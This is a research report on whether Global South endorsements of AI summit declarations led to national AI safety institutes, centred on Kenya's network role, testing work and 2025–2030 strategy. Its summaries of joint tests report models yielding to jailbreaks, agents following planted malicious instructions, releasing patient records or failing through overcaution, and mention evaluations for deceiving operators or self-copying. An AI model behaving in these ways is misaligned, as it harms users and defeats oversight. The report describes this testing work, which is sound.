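# Did Global South signatures on AI summit declarations lead to domestic safety institutions?

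## What the summit texts asked of governments, and how to judge what followed

The AI summits are international meetings where governments, AI companies and researchers discuss what artificial intelligence can do and what could go wrong. The United Kingdom hosted the first, the AI Safety Summit, at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November 2023. The Republic of Korea and the United Kingdom co-chaired the second in Seoul in May 2024. France held the third, the AI Action Summit, in Paris in February 2025, with India as co-organiser. India hosted the fourth in New Delhi in 2026, which produced its own declaration.

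At each of the first three AI summits, governments endorsed one or more short declarations. Kenya, Nigeria, Rwanda, Indonesia, the Philippines, Brazil, Chile and India each endorsed two or three of them. In the same period, a new kind of public body, the AI safety institute, appeared in London, Washington and Tokyo and then elsewhere. Whether the declarations led these eight countries to build safety institutions of their own depends partly on what their governments had agreed to do, which was less than the word "declaration" might suggest.

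### The British model

An AI safety institute is a government-backed technical body that tests AI models and studies their risks. The UK government set up the first one and gave it three jobs in *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023): to run evaluations (systematic tests of what a system can do and how well its safeguards hold), to do basic research on AI safety, and to pass information between governments, companies and researchers. Its early evaluations were to cover whether a system could help people commit crimes such as launching cyberattacks or making biological weapons, effects on society such as biased outputs, the strength of safeguards, and signs that a system might escape human control, such as by deceiving its operators or copying itself.

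Most of that list concerns model risk, meaning harm from what a model can do. Some of it is closer to deployment risk, meaning harm from how and where people use a system, such as an unfair credit score or a health chatbot that fails in a local language. A country where no company builds frontier models (the most capable general-purpose models of the day) may well care more about deployment risk.

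The institute inherited a research team from the Frontier AI Taskforce, which the government had announced in April 2023 with an initial £100 million. The government said it would continue the taskforce's 2024–25 funding every year to the end of the decade, if the need persisted. The institute also had priority access to public supercomputers from the start. Leading companies had pledged to open their models to the taskforce, and the government meant to secure the same access for the institute. Despite these resources, the institute is not a regulator. It does not certify systems as safe and has no say over whether companies release them. In 2025 the government renamed it the AI Security Institute and, according to the OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly rich economies, widened its remit to include AI-enabled cyber threats and hostile uses of AI.

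A body can count as an AI safety institute without regulatory powers or spending on the British scale. *Understanding the First Wave of AI Safety Institutes* (Araujo, Fort and Guest, 2024) compared the British, American and Japanese institutes and found that all three were technical bodies inside government, with a clear mandate for the safety of advanced AI and no regulatory powers. Their scale varied considerably, and the American institute had only $10 million and around a dozen staff. The paper counted seven jurisdictions with an institute or something close to it by October 2024, adding the EU, Singapore, France and Canada to the original three but none of the eight countries.

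Araujo and colleagues also recorded critics' objections that such an institute may be too specialised, neglecting fairness or national competitiveness, may duplicate the work of standards organisations, and may be too close to the companies whose products it tests. A government that had weighed these objections could sign every summit text in good faith and still decide not to found one. Araujo and colleagues thought that a second wave of institutes, with more attention to innovation and AI's benefits, might appeal to developing countries, and they pointed to the debate in India.

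### What governments agreed to at Bletchley

The main text is *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023), published by the UK government. Much of it states shared concern about frontier AI. The first item on its two-item agenda is for governments to identify risks of shared concern and build a common scientific understanding of them. The second is to work on "building respective risk-based policies across our countries". These policies include more transparency from developers, evaluation metrics, tools for safety testing, and "developing relevant public sector capability and scientific research", which is the phrase nearest to a request for a testing body.

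The declaration does not specify what kind of capability a government should develop, how much it should spend or by when, and it sets up no reporting. The signatories recognise that their approaches "may differ based on national circumstances and applicable legal frameworks". They place a "particularly strong responsibility" for testing on the developers of powerful systems. They welcome policies that could help developing countries build capacity, but none of them undertakes to pay for any. The only dated promise is to meet again in 2024.

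A government that wrote a risk-based AI strategy and assigned a couple of officials to follow the subject could therefore claim, with some justification, to have done what it agreed to do. This is a low bar for compliance, and it also makes it hard to credit the declaration with any later AI policy, since almost any policy would be consistent with it.

A smaller group went further in a session on the second day. The UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023), a chair's statement of the session's conclusions, covers ten companies, the EU and ten countries: Australia, Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, the Republic of Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States. In it, governments "plan, depending on their circumstances, to invest in public sector capability for testing". No other sentence from Bletchley comes as close to a promise of money, but the UK government's press release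 described it as a "shared ambition". None of the eight took part, nor did any other low- or middle-income country.

Participants said they would, "as appropriate", look to support safety testing capabilities with developing country partners outside the group, and the United Kingdom said its institute would help other countries develop their own capability. If a testing unit had then appeared in Nairobi or Jakarta with British money or training, the more likely cause would have been this statement, which neither Kenya nor Indonesia had joined, rather than the declaration that both had endorsed.

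### Seoul and Paris

Participants at the Seoul summit were again split into a small group and a large one. On 21 May 2024 the leaders of the same ten countries and the EU agreed the Seoul Declaration and an annex, the Seoul Statement of Intent. In the declaration, which the Australian government reproduced in *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024), the leaders support "existing and ongoing efforts of the participants to this Declaration" to create or expand AI safety institutes, research programmes or other relevant institutions. This is the one leaders' text that supports founding institutes, and its support covers only work that its own participants already had under way.

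In the annex, which covers cooperation between such bodies, leaders commend efforts to set them up and list steps that "may" follow, such as sharing information about models, monitoring safety incidents and building evaluations together. They also say they aim to form an international network. The resulting International Network of AI Safety Institutes opened in San Francisco in November 2024. Kenya was a member, although it had no part in the Statement of Intent.

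The eight countries joined the AI Seoul Summit through the ministers' meeting on the following day. Twenty-seven countries and the EU endorsed the *Seoul Ministerial Statement for Advancing AI Safety, Innovation and Inclusivity* (2024), the most detailed of the texts. On policy, ministers recognise their role "to establish frameworks for managing risks" from frontier models that are commercially or publicly available in their jurisdictions. This role applies even to a country that only uses such models, and the country could fulfil it with a national AI law or strategy.

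On testing, they recognise a growing role in promoting credible external evaluations, but only of frontier models "developed in our jurisdictions" that could pose severe risks. None of the ten companies at the Bletchley testing session was based in any of the eight countries, so the clause covered few or no models there.

Ministers plan to work "through our AI safety institutes or other relevant institutions" to share good practice and evaluation datasets, as appropriate, and to collaborate on guidelines for safety testing. This wording assumes that some institution exists but doesn't ask for a new one, and "other relevant institutions" could cover a ministry department or a standards office. Ministers add that testing methods should take account of cultural and linguistic diversity, which is probably the most useful phrase for a government that wants tests in Swahili or Tagalog. They also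 acknowledge "our different domestic capacities" at the outset. The only timetable is for proposals on the thresholds at which a model's risks become severe, which ministers had the "ambition" of developing before the summit in France. In its press release, *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks*, the UK government described nations as cementing a commitment to collaborate on testing guidelines, although the ministers' actual wording was "We plan to".

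The Paris statement has a different focus from the earlier summit texts. The version published by the Prime Minister of Canada (2025) lists six priorities: wider access to AI, trustworthy AI, innovation without market concentration, the future of work, environmental sustainability and international coordination. It does not mention AI safety institutes or safety testing. Signatories commend the role of Bletchley and Seoul, note the "voluntary commitments launched there", and promise to keep addressing AI's risks to the integrity of information. The practical help on offer is a Public Interest AI platform, launched by a group of founding members, that provides technical assistance for data, computing power, talent and audit. A government could sign in Paris and spend its whole AI budget on data centres and training courses without departing from the statement. The United Kingdom, home of the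 first institute, did not sign, and neither did the United States, as The Brussels Times reported in *Paris Summit* (2025).

None of these six texts binds a government to found or fund anything. None uses the word "shall", which usually marks an obligation in a treaty. None attaches money to a signature or assigns anyone to check on signatories. When EU member states approved the EU's endorsement of the Paris text, the Council of the European Union, in *End of Written Procedure* (2025), filed the decision as "Approval of an NBI", its shorthand for a non-binding instrument.

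### Who signed what

"Signed" is a convenient but slightly misleading word. The Bletchley Declaration's list is headed "The countries represented were", and a government could join after the summit, as New Zealand did in October 2024. A government could also attend without endorsing the declaration. Mexico is missing from the declaration's list but appears among the countries represented in another statement from the same summit, the UK government's *"State of the Science" Report* (2023). Because the lists differ, a signatory is best understood as a government on the official list for a given text.

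| Country | Bletchley Declaration, 2023 | Bletchley safety-testing statement, 2023 | Seoul Declaration and Statement of Intent, 2024 | Seoul Ministerial Statement, 2024 | Paris statement, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kenya | Yes | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Nigeria | Yes | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Rwanda | Yes | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Indonesia | Yes | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Philippines | Yes | No | No | Yes | No |
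| Brazil | Yes | No | No | No | Yes |
| Chile | Yes | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| India | Yes | No | No | Yes | Yes |

Brazil is not on the Seoul ministerial list. The copies published by Japan's communications ministry and the Australian government both omit it, along with China and Ireland, without explanation. Brazil is therefore a useful comparison, because if it went on to build as much as the seven countries that endorsed the ministerial text, the text is unlikely to explain what those seven built.

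The Philippines' absence from the Paris signatories is a little less certain. Canada's list has 58 countries, the EU and the African Union Commission, but AL24 News, in *61 Countries Sign Declaration on AI at Paris Summit* (2025), reported a count of 61 countries from the French presidency. A fuller list might include the Philippines.

The two columns of "No" are the most informative part of the table. Governments expressed their strongest support for testing capacity and safety institutes in texts written at meetings the eight did not attend, and the eight endorsed only a more general version.

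### What attendance brought at little cost

The countries invited to Bletchley did get one concrete thing, a role in the *International AI Safety Report*. Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist, chairs the report, which regularly reviews the scientific evidence on advanced AI. The countries at Bletchley agreed to support it, and the United Kingdom provides the secretariat. Each invited country may nominate a member to the report's Expert Advisory Panel.

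By July 2025, seven of the eight countries had nominated someone to the panel, according to the list in the UK government's notice *International AI Safety Report*. Brazil, Chile and India nominated university academics. Kenya nominated Mary Kerema of its ICT ministry, Nigeria nominated Olubunmi Ajala, an adviser to the communications minister, and Rwanda nominated Crystal Rugege, who runs the country's Centre for the Fourth Industrial Revolution. Indonesia's nominee, Hammam Riza, heads KORIKA, a body for industrial AI research. The Philippines had not yet named anyone, but the report's second edition (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026) includes it among the nominating countries.

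Countries invited to the summit received panel seats whether or not they signed the declaration. The notice assigns places to the 30 nations "that were invited", and Mexico holds one although it is not on the declaration's list. Panel members have little power, since they give technical feedback but the writing team has full discretion over the content. They are also supposed to promote the findings at home. A government can fill a seat with one professor and a few days of reading, so a nomination shows contact with the field but very little about domestic capacity. Nominations are useful as evidence mainly because they identify the people involved. If Kerema or Rugege later helps found a national testing body, there will be a possible link to investigate.

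### Four checks

The first check for each country is whether a law, decree, cabinet decision or ministerial order has given a named public institution the task of testing AI models or studying their risks. A speech announcing an institute does not meet this check, and neither does an advisory council that meets twice a year. Giving a data protection authority new powers over AI is a real development, but it should be recorded as a policy development.

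The next criterion is whether the institution has a budget line or a grant, a director, and people with the skills to run an evaluation. The American institute's dozen or so employees are a fairer standard for Rwanda than Britain's £100 million.

To pass the check on published tests, a body must let outsiders read what it tested, how, and with what result. Work on deployment risk counts in full, since a study of how a model handles medical questions in Hausa is as much a safety test as a study of cyberattacks. Taking part in a joint testing exercise, in which members of the International Network test the same models and compare methods, also counts in full if the country's own contribution is visible. The UK AISI published one such exercise on AI agents in July 2025, covering leaks of sensitive information, fraud and cybersecurity. A country may well have the founding decree but nothing that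 meets the other two checks, a pattern that scholars of organisations call decoupling.

The last check, evidence of a link to the summits, is the hardest, because a government may have created a body after signing a declaration but for other reasons. Four kinds of evidence are relevant, but none is enough alone.

Timing can rule out a link more easily than it can establish one. Britain launched its institute at Bletchley, but the institute grew out of a taskforce set up in April 2023, seven months before any government endorsed the declaration. The summit gave it publicity and a new name, but the money and researchers were already in place. Likewise, a national strategy published in early 2024 was probably in draft before Bletchley. Budgets and statutes take a year or more, so a lack of recorded action by mid-2024 was unsurprising, but a continued lack in late 2026 is some evidence against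 a link.

Documents give more direct evidence of a summit's influence. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes (2024) describes itself in its mission statement as "affirming and building on" the Seoul Statement of Intent, and a national decree or budget paper could cite the Bletchley Declaration in the same way. But officials can easily add a citation to a plan they had already settled. A cabinet paper that gives the summit as the reason for a new budget line would be far stronger evidence than a mention in a preamble.

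It also matters whether the officials who went to the summits, or the panel members their governments nominated, went on to design the institution, and whether a foreign government or foundation that had been active at the summits paid for it. Either link suggests that the summits influenced the institution, though possibly through personal contact and grants, with the signature as a by-product.

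Governments that signed at Bletchley might have taken the same steps without signing, because Britain chose its guests and had good reason to invite governments already working on AI. Comparing them with South Africa, Malaysia and Eswatini, which were not on the Bletchley list, helps check for this selection effect. If those three took similar steps at a similar pace, signing explains little. Three countries are a small control group, and South Africa signed in Paris, so it can serve as a comparison only for Bletchley.

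The choice of the eight affects the answer as well. China, Singapore, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates all endorsed the Bletchley Declaration, and many people would place some or all of them in the Global South. Singapore and the two Gulf states are rich enough that the cost of a small institute is no obstacle, and China develops frontier models itself, so its reasons for testing them hardly depend on a summit. (Income does not draw the line cleanly. The World Bank classes Chile as a high-income country too.)

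Leaving these four out probably makes the record look emptier than it is. Singapore would add a clear success on the first two checks, having designated its Digital Trust Centre as its AI safety institute in May 2024. It would be weaker evidence that signing was the cause, because the centre had received its set-up funding in 2022. Singapore also belonged to the small groups at both Bletchley and Seoul, so little can be inferred from it about governments that endorsed only the general texts. China is harder to classify, since Araujo and colleagues found a Chinese AI Safety Network in 2024 but saw little government involvement in it. Omitting the Gulf states matters more, because they signed the same general texts at Bletchley and Seoul as most of the eight and had money to spare. If they had built testing bodies soon afterwards, that would suggest that any inaction elsewhere was due more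 to a shortage of funds than to the weakness of the texts.

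## Kenya's membership of the International Network of AI Safety Institutes

Kenya was the only one of the eight countries to be a founding member of the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, and the network's only African founding member. It joined about a year after endorsing the Bletchley Declaration. At the time, it had no AI safety institute and had not signed the Seoul Statement of Intent, from which the network grew. Kenya is the first case to examine for evidence that a signature brought real testing work to a developing country.

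### How Kenya got a seat

Gina Raimondo, then US commerce secretary, launched the network at the Seoul summit in May 2024. The obvious members were the EU and the ten countries that had just agreed the Statement of Intent with it, including Germany and Italy. *The AI Safety Institute International Network* (2024), a paper from the Washington think tank CSIS, reports that Raimondo and the secretary of state, Antony Blinken, confirmed in September that Kenya would be the final founding member instead. Germany and Italy took part only through the EU's seat.

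The United States announced Kenya's entry, and also hosted and chaired the first meeting. CSIS does not explain the choice of Kenya. The United States may have wanted an African member because every other member was a high-income country or the EU, while the network's mission statement commits it to engaging countries "at all levels of development". That would not explain why the United States preferred Kenya to Nigeria or Rwanda, which had endorsed the same summit texts.

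Kenya's signature can't have been enough to secure its membership. Six of the other seven countries had endorsed the same Bletchley and Seoul texts without becoming founding members, and Germany and Italy had signed the Statement of Intent without becoming founding members either. The network came out of the Seoul summit and would probably not exist in this form without it, but Kenya's entry depended on a decision that two American officials announced four months after the summit. Attending the summits may have made Kenyan officials familiar to the Americans by then, though none of the accounts of the launch connects the invitation with Kenya's endorsements.

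### Joining without an institute

The mission statement of the International Network of AI Safety Institutes allows both AI safety institutes and "government mandated offices that facilitate AI safety and evaluation" to be members. It does not define a mandate or set a minimum for staff or spending, so a government could join by naming an office and sending someone to the meeting. Members plan to cooperate on research, testing, guidance and inclusion, but only "in line with our mandates", and most of the promises include the words "as appropriate".

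In *Key questions for the International Network of AI Safety Institutes*, Adan, Guest and Araujo (2024) found no formal procedure for deciding who was eligible to join or how members would make decisions. They thought the network was better understood as a group of separate bodies than as a single organisation.

France, like Kenya, was a member without a formally designated AI safety institute, but it already had an evaluation programme run by two established research organisations, the metrology laboratory LNE and the computing institute Inria. CSIS took the inclusion of France, Kenya and Australia as a sign that more institutes were on the way.

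Philip Thigo, Kenya's Special Envoy for Technology, represented the country in San Francisco. *Kenya Joins Inaugural International AI Safety Network in San Francisco*, a report by the state broadcaster KBC, quotes him calling Kenya a founding member. *Ambassador Thigo Leads Kenya’s Participation in Historic AI Safety Network Launch*, Mabonga's article for the Kenya News Agency, quotes his plenary speech about creating a "global platform for technical expertise". Neither report mentions a legal mandate, staff numbers, a budget or a testing unit for his office. On this evidence, the office looks more like a diplomatic post than the "technical organisation" the mission statement describes.

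The gap in resources between Kenya and other members was probably large. *The global AI safety institute network, explained*, a survey by the European think tank Centre for Future Generations, reports that the EU's AI Office started with €46.5 million and that Canada set aside 50 million Canadian dollars over five years. The survey was written before Kenya joined and contains no Kenyan figure.

The network applies the label "government mandated" to a whole class of members. The label isn't enough to establish that Kenya has a mandated body, because it doesn't show that a Kenyan law, decree or ministerial order gave anyone the task of testing AI models. Kenya's plan for a national institute needs separate evidence.

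### The proposal to rank members

Adan, Guest and Araujo suggested replacing the loose arrangement with three tiers. Core members would be countries with an established institute or an equivalent national body. They would vote, lead working groups and have access to everything the network shared. Associate members, whose governments were still at an early stage in their work on AI safety, would join working groups, see selected material and take part in some decisions without a vote. The lowest tier, observers, would include companies, universities and international organisations as well as other countries.

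Kenya would probably have been an associate under the proposal's criteria, though the proposal does not assign it to a tier. As an associate, it could have joined some discussions of the network's decisions, but it could not have voted or led a working group. It also could not have held a seat on the proposed secretariat, since both the permanent and the rotating seats were for core members.

The case for tiers of access is that some evaluation results concern national security, such as those from tests of how well a model helps with cyberattacks. Sharing these results with a government that has weak computer security is risky, and if every member has to receive every result, members may share very little.

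Kenya might have gained something too. The commentary proposed joint funding that could help members without resources take part in working groups, which the mission statement does not offer. A vote in return for building an institute would also have been a more concrete incentive than anything in the summit declarations. (The authors did not want every country to found an institute just to join. They mention regional institutes as an alternative, which for Kenya could have meant sharing a seat with its neighbours.)

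The network's mission statement and later test reports list members without ranks, so Kenya formally had the same standing as the United States. But members did very different amounts of work in the joint tests.

### Testing models in Kiswahili

The network ran its first joint test before it formally opened. The Singapore AI Safety Institute's *A Pilot Testing Exercise from the International Network of AI Safety Institutes* (2024) describes the test as a proof of concept led by the American, British and Singaporean institutes. They tested Llama 3.1 405B, a large model from Meta, on three benchmarks, one of them in 14 languages. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) codes the documented role of every member in the network's three published exercises. It reports that the model did far better in English than in Yoruba or Swahili, and finds no recorded African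 role in that analysis.

Kenya's first documented work was in a multilingual testing exercise, which the network presented in Paris in February 2025. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) gives the full account. Singapore led the exercise and tested two models, Mistral Large and Gemma 2 27B, in ten languages, including Kiswahili (Swahili). Both are open-weight models, which anyone can download and run.

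The test set had 699 prompts: 251 attempts at jailbreaking (tricking a model into ignoring its safeguards), 148 about privacy, and 100 each about intellectual property, violent crime and non-violent crime. Translating them from English into nine other languages produced more than 6,000 new prompts. A third model then judged whether each reply was acceptable and whether it was a refusal. Fluent speakers also marked the replies, and their judgement overrode the model's where the two differed. The published results come from a single run in each language.

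Across all languages, people judged an average of 85.1% of one model's replies acceptable and 73.7% of the other's. The rates in every language were within about 10 to 15 percentage points of those in English. In Kiswahili, as in Japanese and Korean, the models were weak against jailbreaking, and at least one gave acceptable replies only about half the time. The two models differed by up to 31 points in some categories of harm in Kiswahili. The published results do not name the models, so they cannot help a Kenyan bank or ministry choose between the two.

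The Kiswahili chapter, credited to "Kenya AISI", describes how the models failed. They mixed English into their answers, or warned that something was illegal after giving part of the instructions. One model refused to reveal a secret word but included the word in its refusal. Another reply opened with "Samahani, siwezi" ("Sorry, I can't"), but the judging model recorded it as no refusal. The chapter gives no counts, so a reader cannot tell how common each failure was.

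The exercise also had a cybersecurity part, led by the United Kingdom. The network's summary, *Improving Methodologies for AI Model Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2025), mentions Japanese and Korean translations for this part but no Kiswahili version or Kenyan contribution.

### Ten fraud tasks from Kenya

Kenya had a larger role in the next joint testing exercise, which covered AI agents. An agent is a model that can plan and use software tools, so it might send a fraudulent email where a chatbot would only draft one. The European Commission's *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise* (2025) records that the results came out on 17 July 2025 to accompany a meeting of the network in Vancouver. The United Kingdom led the cybersecurity tests, and Singapore led the tests on fraud and leaks of sensitive information, which used English and eight other languages.

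Most of the fraud and leakage tasks came from public benchmarks, but Kenya wrote ten new fraud tasks, including phishing and impersonation. These made up about an eighth of all the fraud tasks. Kenya also wrote the tools an agent would need to carry them out, which were simulated, so no one could be harmed. France was the only other member outside the lead institutes to supply new tasks. *International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes a common set of English tasks that members translated, so agents apparently faced the Kenyan tasks in French and Korean as well as Kiswahili.

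Each language had 156 tasks. The agents were two unnamed models, a larger one with closed weights and a smaller one with open weights. Two other models judged the agents' actions, and human annotators assessed them separately.

The criteria for passing depended on the task. If the user asked for something harmful, the agent had to refuse outright, and it failed if it started the job before stopping. Some harmless requests led the agent to a file or web page containing a planted malicious instruction, which it had to ignore without refusing the original job. Other harmless requests were vague or risky, and the agent had to finish safely or ask a question. An agent could therefore fail by being clumsy or overcautious as well as by doing harm.

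The Kenyan annotators passed the larger model on 51% of the Kiswahili tasks and the smaller one on 20%:

| Type of task | Risk | Number of tasks | Larger model passed | Smaller model passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful request | Fraud | 64 | 39% | 19% |
| Harmful request | Leakage | 29 | 21% | 0% |
| Harmless request with a planted instruction | Fraud | 13 | 100% | 0% |
| Harmless request with a planted instruction | Leakage | 25 | 68% | 48% |
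| Harmless request that was vague or risky | Leakage | 25 | 72% | 28% |

The averages for all languages were about 46% and 23%, so the overall Kiswahili results were not unusual, but the perfect score in the third row is. On fraud tasks with planted instructions, the larger model passed 31% in English, 23% in Japanese and 8% in Mandarin, according to the Japanese and Australian chapters of the same report. Seah and colleagues do not explain the difference. The agent may have failed in Kiswahili before it could act on the planted instructions, or the Kenyan annotators may have applied the rule for a pass more generously than annotators elsewhere. With 13 tasks and one run, either is possible. If the model had passed those tasks at the same rate as in English, its overall Kiswahili pass rate would have been about 45%, close to its average for all languages.

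The written findings are probably more useful to a Kenyan regulator than the percentages, because they describe deployment risks that a bank or clinic could recognise. The smaller model often switched to English and was especially likely to help with phishing and impersonation. The larger model sometimes released patient records for "research purposes" without checking who would receive them.

The exercise also showed why people fluent in Kiswahili had to do the marking. The two judging models disagreed with the Kenyan annotators on roughly 38% and 42% of the tasks, and across languages disagreement was highest for Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili. In the earlier language exercise, disagreement for Kiswahili had been 5% or less. Agents are harder to judge than chat replies, and the judging models were different, but a change in procedure may also have contributed to the increase. Annotators in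 the language exercise could see the automated verdict while they marked, which may have led some of them to agree with it. After feedback from participants, the organisers left the verdict off the main annotation sheet for the agent exercise.

### Who did the work, and who learned from it

In both exercises, Singapore ran the Kiswahili tests on its own open-source toolkit, Moonshot, and supplied the annotation guides. Kenya annotated the results and wrote the analysis. For the agent exercise, it also translated the tasks and helped examine records from the cybersecurity tests. Adan and colleagues found no record of Kenya running a model in any exercise. France, South Korea and Australia, which like Kenya helped design the agent exercise but did not lead it, all ran their own tests.

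Adan and colleagues classify Kenya's part in both exercises as "extractive collaboration", meaning that local participants supply labour, data or some of the design while outsiders control the computing and the overall framework. That seems right for the language exercise but a little harsh for the agent exercise, where Kenya chose the subject of ten tasks and its contributors are named as co-authors. There is no record of Canada running models either, so poverty can't be the whole explanation. Adan and colleagues acknowledge that published reports may omit some of what participants did and don't show whether a member chose its role or had no alternative.

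Permission was probably not the main obstacle, at least for the language exercise, because its organisers put the prompts and metrics on Moonshot for public use and both models were free to download. A Kenyan team with an engineer and suitable processors could have repeated the Kiswahili tests without asking Singapore. Adan and colleagues describe a speech-recognition study by Sunbird AI, a Ugandan organisation, that needed about 20 hours of processor time, paid for by a foundation. Testing two large language models is a different job, and computing is only part of the cost, but a small public body might be able to afford it.

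It is harder to say whether the Kenyan state learned anything. The author lists group people by country, and their order suggests that the same four Kenyan contributors took part in both exercises: Angela Kinuthia, Michael Michie, Stephanie Kasaon and Jean Wangari. Neither report names their employers. The label "Kenya AISI" does not show who employed them, because members could bring in outsiders. *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (2025), from Australia's Department of Industry, Science and Resources, lists the organisations whose researchers the Australian government drew on, including a university institute and Harmony Intelligence, an AI safety company. The four Kenyan contributors could be civil servants, academics or contractors.

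Adan and colleagues write that Kenya AISI has a permanent evaluation team and a multi-year mandate, and lacks only dedicated computing. If so, Kenya would be close to passing the checks on a mandated body and on staff. But they cite no source for this, and it should not count until a budget document or an official order supports it.

Kenya passes the check on published tests because its contribution to a joint exercise is public. Four people also gained experience marking model behaviour, and by the second round the Kenyan team was writing tasks for agents. Whether the state now has any of that skill depends on who employs these people.

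### The network under its new name

In late 2025 the network became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. The new name drops "safety" and "institutes", which makes it seem less odd for a member to have no institute. It also suits the joint exercises, whose organisers were more interested in how to test models than in judging them.

Kenya still appears to be a member. In November 2026, Adan and colleagues called it the network's only African member. Its membership also does not seem to depend on American sponsorship now, since the United States, which had announced Kenya's entry, did not take part in the agent exercise.

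Kenya's current role in the network is less clear. The UK AI Security Institute published a piece in 2026 on points of consensus and open questions in AI evaluation, so discussion of methods has continued. But by October 2026 Adan and colleagues had found no joint exercise published after the one on agents, so Kenya's last documented contribution dates from July 2025. Singapore and the United Kingdom can keep testing models between exercises. Kenya relied on Singapore to run the Kiswahili tests in both of its rounds, so without its own testing team and computing, it probably stops getting practice when the joint exercises pause.

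## What Kenya has built at home

In its *Kenya Artificial Intelligence Strategy 2025-2030* (2025), the Government of Kenya promised to found a body that could run its own tests. The strategy came out in March 2025, four months after the International Network opened in San Francisco. It is mostly about growth. Its stated vision is for Kenya to lead the region in AI research, innovation and commercialisation, and it treats safety as part of governance, one of its seven themes.

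### A promised institute

Objective 5.2 of the governance theme is to develop "risk and safety frameworks" for AI. The government plans to write local ethical and safety standards and apply them through safety audits or conformity assessments, which check that a product meets a standard. It also plans to develop "a national AI risk and safety institute" (project 5.2.3).

The strategy names no host, founding law, budget, staff or opening date for the institute, and doesn't explain what the institute would test. It is much more specific about some other projects. The government wants three AI-capable data centres and a national semiconductor plant within five years, a package of data and computing resources for 500 start-ups, and training for 1,000 potential investors. A chip plant is far harder to build than a testing team of a dozen people, so the institute's missing date probably reflects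 priorities more than difficulty. The milestones in the executive summary include a national AI policy, research hubs and pilot projects, but not the institute.

The only indicator for objective 5.2 is the number of ethical and safety policies and regulations adopted. By that measure, the government could succeed without founding the institute, or by founding one that never tested a model. Another indicator, under the ethics theme, tracks whether reports of unsafe or harmful AI behaviour fall. This is closer to what citizens would care about, but reports could also fall because people stopped making them, and Kenya would first need a body to receive them. The strategy proposes a complaints mechanism for this and suggests the Commission on Administrative Justice, the national ombudsman, as an example.

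The promise has no legal force either. Inside Privacy's *Kenya's AI Strategy 2025–2030*, a law firm's note for companies, points out that the strategy is not binding. Even people close to the drafting seem unsure whether Kenya will create the institute. The Centre for Intellectual Property and Information Technology Law (CIPIT) at Strathmore University supplied the strategy's legal expert and a member of its working group. CIPIT's *Kenya's Efforts in AI and Implementation Plan* lists the standards and audits as things Kenya will do, but says it will "potentially" develop the institute.

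Almost a year later, Kenya still had not settled who was responsible for the strategy as a whole. In February 2026 the International Science Council (2026) described a "proposed AI Task Force" that would oversee it with universities, companies and civil society, on a timeline still to be decided. No host, founding law, budget line, staff or opening date for the institute has become public since then.

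### Where the idea came from

The Government of Kenya refers to Bletchley in two passages of the strategy, both about developments abroad. In one, it cites the Bletchley Declaration and a set of G7 principles as examples of international cooperation. In the other, it credits the British summit with advancing the creation of AI safety institutes, and summarises the declaration as a call to identify AI's risks and base policy on them. The second passage is the best documentary evidence of a link between the summits and the planned institute, because it shows that the drafters knew about such institutes and associated them with Bletchley.

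Neither passage mentions that Kenya endorsed the declaration. A table of national strengths comes closest, citing Kenya's "participation and ratification of global events and issues on AI" as evidence of political will, without naming any. The strategy also does not mention Kenya's membership of the International Network, although the network had presented its Kiswahili results in Paris the month before. Drafting may have finished too early to include it. But if the ministry saw the institute as Kenya's contribution to the network, it would have had good reason to add a sentence about the membership.

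Several parts of objective 5.2 have more obvious origins in Kenya or elsewhere in Africa. Kenya's National Digital Master Plan for 2022 to 2032, which predates Bletchley, called for a national AI strategy covering safety, standards and evaluation tools. Kenya would therefore probably have written a strategy with something on safety even without the summit. The African Union's continental AI strategy, which Kenya's strategy discusses in more detail than it discusses Bletchley, proposes ways of testing AI before use and bodies to certify it.

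In consultation interviews, several officials and development partners told the drafting team that Kenya needed platforms for testing AI and "sandboxes", where developers can try out products under supervision. Respondents to an online survey wanted independent bodies to evaluate AI projects and assess their effects regularly. Focus group participants, however, warned that too much regulation could hurt small companies.

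These sources can explain the standards, the audits and the interest in testing. They explain less well why the government chose an institute, a model Britain had made prominent at Bletchley. The summit may have influenced that choice, but that doesn't show that Kenya's signature did, because a government that had stayed away could have read about the British institute and copied it.

An institute that followed the consultations would also differ from the British one. Some interviewees wanted Kenya to define AI safety for the Global South, but the strategy's glossary does not define the term, though it has entries for edge computing and small language models. The public concerns listed in the strategy are mostly about deployment risk, such as job losses, misuse of personal data, biased systems and surveillance. The strategy also mentions cyberattacks and deepfakes, but as one challenge among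 several.

### The people and the funders

The strategy's lists of technical experts, working group members and steering committee members do not include Philip Thigo, the technology envoy who represented Kenya in San Francisco, or Mary Kerema, Kenya's nominee to the *International AI Safety Report* panel. They may have been consulted, but there is no sign that these two officials, who had the closest ties to the summits, designed the institute.

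One person probably links the working group to the network's joint tests at a lower level. The group included Michael Michie, listed under the company Bluebeetle AI, and a Michael Michie was also one of the four Kenyans who worked on the tests. *Kenya bets Sh152 billion on AI to become Africa's technology hub*, a March 2026 article in the Nairobi newspaper The Standard, describes him as co-founder and chief executive of another company, EverseTech. If this is the same man, as seems likely, at least one of the four testers had his main job in the private sector. The skills he gained from the tests would then be available in Kenya, but the state would have to hire or contract him to use them.

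His place in the working group isn't evidence that the network led to the institute. Participants in the strategy's early workshops elected the group, so he could have joined as a member of Kenya's AI community without the network's help.

Foreign governments paid for much of the drafting. The strategy's last page credits the EU and Germany's development ministry with financial support, which the German development agency GIZ administered. The acknowledgements also thank Canada's International Development Research Centre and the British foreign office. Four of the working group's roughly two dozen members were GIZ staff, and one of them also sat on the steering committee.

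All four donors had belonged to the small group at Bletchley that said it would look to support safety testing in developing countries. Their help in Kenya is more simply explained as ordinary aid than as a first step towards keeping that promise, since development agencies often help governments write digital strategies. The acknowledgements don't mention the summits. The EU and German money produced a strategy document, and none of it is known to have trained or paid anyone to test models.

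### The cost and who might pay

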